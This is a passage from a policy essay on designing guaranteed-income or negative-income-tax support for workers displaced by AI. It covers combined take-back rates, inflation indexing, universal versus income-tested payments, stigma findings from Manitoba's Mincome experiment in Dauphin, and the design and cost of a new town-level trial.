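combined rate = 50% + 30% = 80%

If the housing programme also counts the guaranteed income as income, the combined rate is lower. Each extra dollar of wages reduces the guaranteed income by 50 cents, so total income rises by only 50 cents, and the subsidy falls by 30% of that:

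combined rate = 50% + 30% × (100% − 50%) = 65%

| | Total without the job | Total with the job | Gain from working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing subsidy counts wages only | $26,000 | $30,000 | $4,000 |
| Housing subsidy counts wages and guaranteed income | $21,200 | $28,200 | $7,000 |

The second method rewards work more, but it leaves the worker $4,800 poorer while unemployed. The larger reward may justify that loss when jobs are plentiful, but when jobs are scarce it achieves little, and the loss falls on people who cannot avoid it. Either way, one agency should limit the combined rate, because separate departments can each choose a reasonable rate and still leave a worker with 20 cents of each extra dollar. Income and payroll taxes would take part of that.

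The experiments let single mothers who left welfare keep their medical cover, but some still refused the payments for fear of losing it. Protecting medical cover matters more for displaced workers, since many Americans get health insurance through their jobs and lose it when laid off. If free cover ended as soon as someone earned a dollar above a limit, a small raise could cost a family thousands of dollars. Medical cover should therefore not depend on whether a person receives the cash payment.

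### Inflation

Mincome had a budget fixed in dollars. Canadian prices rose by more than a quarter between 1974 and 1977, so the rising cost of payments left less money for research.

A permanent programme with a fixed budget would have to cut payments or turn people away just when layoffs were rising. In the earlier budget example, the cost of payments rose more than sixfold when a fifth of households lost well-paid jobs. The law should therefore guarantee the payment to everyone who qualifies, whatever the total cost.

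The guarantee also has to rise with prices. Suppose that prices and wages both rise by 8% a year for three years but the guarantee stays at $16,000. Someone with no earnings can then buy 21% less. A worker whose pay rises from $20,000 to about $25,200 can buy the same amount with it as before, but the payment falls from $6,000 to $3,400. That is $2,700 in the original dollars, a cut of 55%. Failing to adjust for inflation therefore takes a larger share of the payment from people with jobs than from people without them.

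Over time, a guarantee that rises only with prices falls behind other people's incomes. If those incomes grow 2% a year faster than prices, a guarantee that starts at half of the typical income falls to about a third of it after 20 years. Governments often tie benefits to wages to prevent this, but that would not help if AI made the economy richer while holding wages down. Tying the guarantee to national output per person would give recipients a share of the growth whether or not wages kept up.

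### Negative income tax or universal payment

A universal payment large enough to live on looks very expensive. The economists Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, whom Riddell and Riddell quote, estimate that it would cost the United States about twice as much as all existing transfers. In British Columbia, a government panel on basic income recommended improving existing programmes instead. Its chairman, David Green, and two colleagues later wrote that a universal payment there would cost more than twice as much as an income-tested one that reduced poverty by the same amount.

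These comparisons depend heavily on how they treat taxes. In the opening section's table of two equivalent schemes, the government paid the four households $22,000 under the negative income tax and collected $9,000 from them in tax. Under the universal payment, it paid them $64,000 and collected $51,000. The net cost was $13,000 either way. A universal payment has a higher net cost only if better-off households don't pay all of it back in tax.

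The larger flow of money is still a political problem, because voters would see much higher taxes and some might doubt that the cheques would keep pace. It would also be harder to manage during mass displacement, when fewer people would be earning wages to tax.

A universal payment would help a newly unemployed worker sooner than a monthly negative income tax would. A worker who lost a job at the end of June would receive $1,333 in July, just as in June, without having to tell anyone. Under the negative income tax, the worker would report July's income at the end of the month and be paid in August, if the agency kept up with claims. The delay mattered less in the experiments, where most families had some earnings and staff already knew them.

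A government could get much of that speed at a lower gross cost by registering every adult in advance and paying automatically when payroll records show that wages have stopped. People without regular payroll records would still have to apply. If the government cannot build this system before large layoffs begin, the universal payment is the safer choice, because the government would not need to find out who has lost a job.

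### Stigma in Dauphin

People on a negative income tax receive money that their better-off neighbours do not, which could make them feel ashamed of claiming it. Calnitsky looked for this shame in an August 1976 survey completed by 407 household heads on Mincome in Dauphin and 40 people on ordinary Manitoba welfare.

| | On Mincome | On welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Never had trouble in the community because of the programme | 98% | 72% |
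| Never felt embarrassed around people who were not on it | 92% | 65% |
| Would join the other programme if it raised their income | 6% | 70% |

Calnitsky thinks people accepted Mincome partly because it put low-paid workers, the unemployed and former welfare recipients under the same rules. Mincome also operated by mail, while people on welfare usually collected their money in person and could get unexpected home visits. One man who rejected welfare as "accepting something for nothing" joined Mincome because it might benefit him at some point.

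The gaps are too large to be due to chance, even with only 40 people on welfare. But the two groups differed in other ways. Single parents headed half of the welfare households, compared with 16% of the Mincome households. People who would have been ashamed to take Mincome money may also have stayed out of the programme, and so out of the survey.

Officials presented Mincome as research that would help all Canadians. About a quarter of the reasons people gave for joining were wanting to help the study, being asked to join, or curiosity. Officials could not present a permanent programme as research, but they could copy Mincome's common rules and payments by mail.

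More recent evidence also suggests that programme design matters. In *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, Lasky-Fink, Wallace and Linos (2026) ran four survey experiments on American benefits and found that perceived stigma varied significantly between programmes. The surveys covered more than 11,000 people, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Mass job loss might reduce the shame of claiming, because more recipients would have long work records, but nobody has tested this.

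### What a new trial would need

Governments still run trials of the negative income tax. Riddell and Riddell mention one in Barcelona from 2017 to 2019 and another in Seoul that began in 2021. Neither was designed to test what happens when AI removes a large share of an area's jobs.

A trial that could test cash support after automation would enrol people soon after a layoff, including older and better-paid workers, as well as young people who cannot find a first job. It would also have to cover whole local labour markets. Mincome had the right structure in Dauphin, where it covered the entire town, but it included too few such towns. Calnitsky and Latner write that no rich country has tested a guaranteed income on an entire town before or since.

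Suppose changes in employment typically differ by about 2 percentage points between towns for reasons unrelated to the payments. Comparing one town with another would then give a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way. With ten towns in each group, chosen at random, the margin shrinks to about 1.8 points, small enough to detect a fall in employment like the one in OpenResearch's trial. The researchers should count everyone's employment, not just recipients', because an unemployed neighbour may take a job that a recipient gives up.

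People would also have to believe that the money will last. Organisers in Denver broke a twenty-year promise, so any new promise should be fully funded from the start. To pay a household $8,000 a year for 20 years, a trust earning 3% above inflation would need about $119,000. Covering 800 households in each of ten towns would take about $950 million, nearly five times what Anthropic has promised for research trials. A ten-year trial would cost a little over half as much, but researchers would learn less from it about retirement and career changes.

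Earnings data should come from employers and tax records for both groups, with surveys to pick up informal work. *A Critical Analysis of Basic Income Experiments for Researchers, Policymakers, and Citizens* (Widerquist, 2018) includes the Hawthorne effect in its list of difficulties. People may change their behaviour because they know that researchers are studying them. Official records would reduce the need for frequent interviews, which remind participants that they are being studied. They would not solve the streetlight effect, also on the list, which is the tendency to study what is easy to measure instead of what matters most.

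The organisers of a new experiment should publish what would count as success before the first payment, which the planners of the 1960s never did. In 1981 GAO recommended that Congress require agencies to set out expected results and standards for judging them before starting such research. The federal health department replied that comprehensive planning could be impractical and could inhibit research. That is a fair reason to let researchers add questions later, but the main test should still be defined at the start. For displaced workers, the test might combine a minimum gain in family income with a limit on any fall in total local employment.

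The organisers should also set aside money to analyse and publish the results, so that rising payments cannot use it up as they did in Manitoba. Even in the United States, the final reports from Gary and Seattle-Denver were still not widely available by 1986, as Munnell noted.

| Design choice in the 1970s | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports and payments | Yes | Displaced workers need help soon after their wages stop, and payroll data can replace many of the forms |
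| Past high earnings count as current income | In part | This is fair for seasonal work but delays help after a permanent job loss |
| Only part of a family's savings counts as income | Yes | Displaced workers can get help before they have spent their savings |
| Families apply for the payment | No | Many eligible people may not claim, and mass layoffs could overwhelm the agency |
| The payment replaces welfare instead of adding to it | In part | This avoids very high combined take-back rates, but other benefits such as housing aid need the same protection |
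| Families keep their medical cover | Yes | Many displaced workers lose health insurance along with their jobs |
| A budget fixed in dollars | No | Inflation and layoffs both raise the cost of the payments |
| Payments based on household income | In part | This costs less than paying individuals but can reward couples for separating |
| The same rules for everyone, with payments by mail | Yes | This probably reduced stigma in Dauphin and does not depend on the state of the job market |
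| Officials present the payment as research | No | A permanent programme is not an experiment |
| Random assignment of scattered families | In part | This measures how individuals respond but misses changes in wages and who fills the vacant jobs |
| Payments for three to five years | No | Displaced workers may need support for much longer, and people plan differently when they know the money will end |
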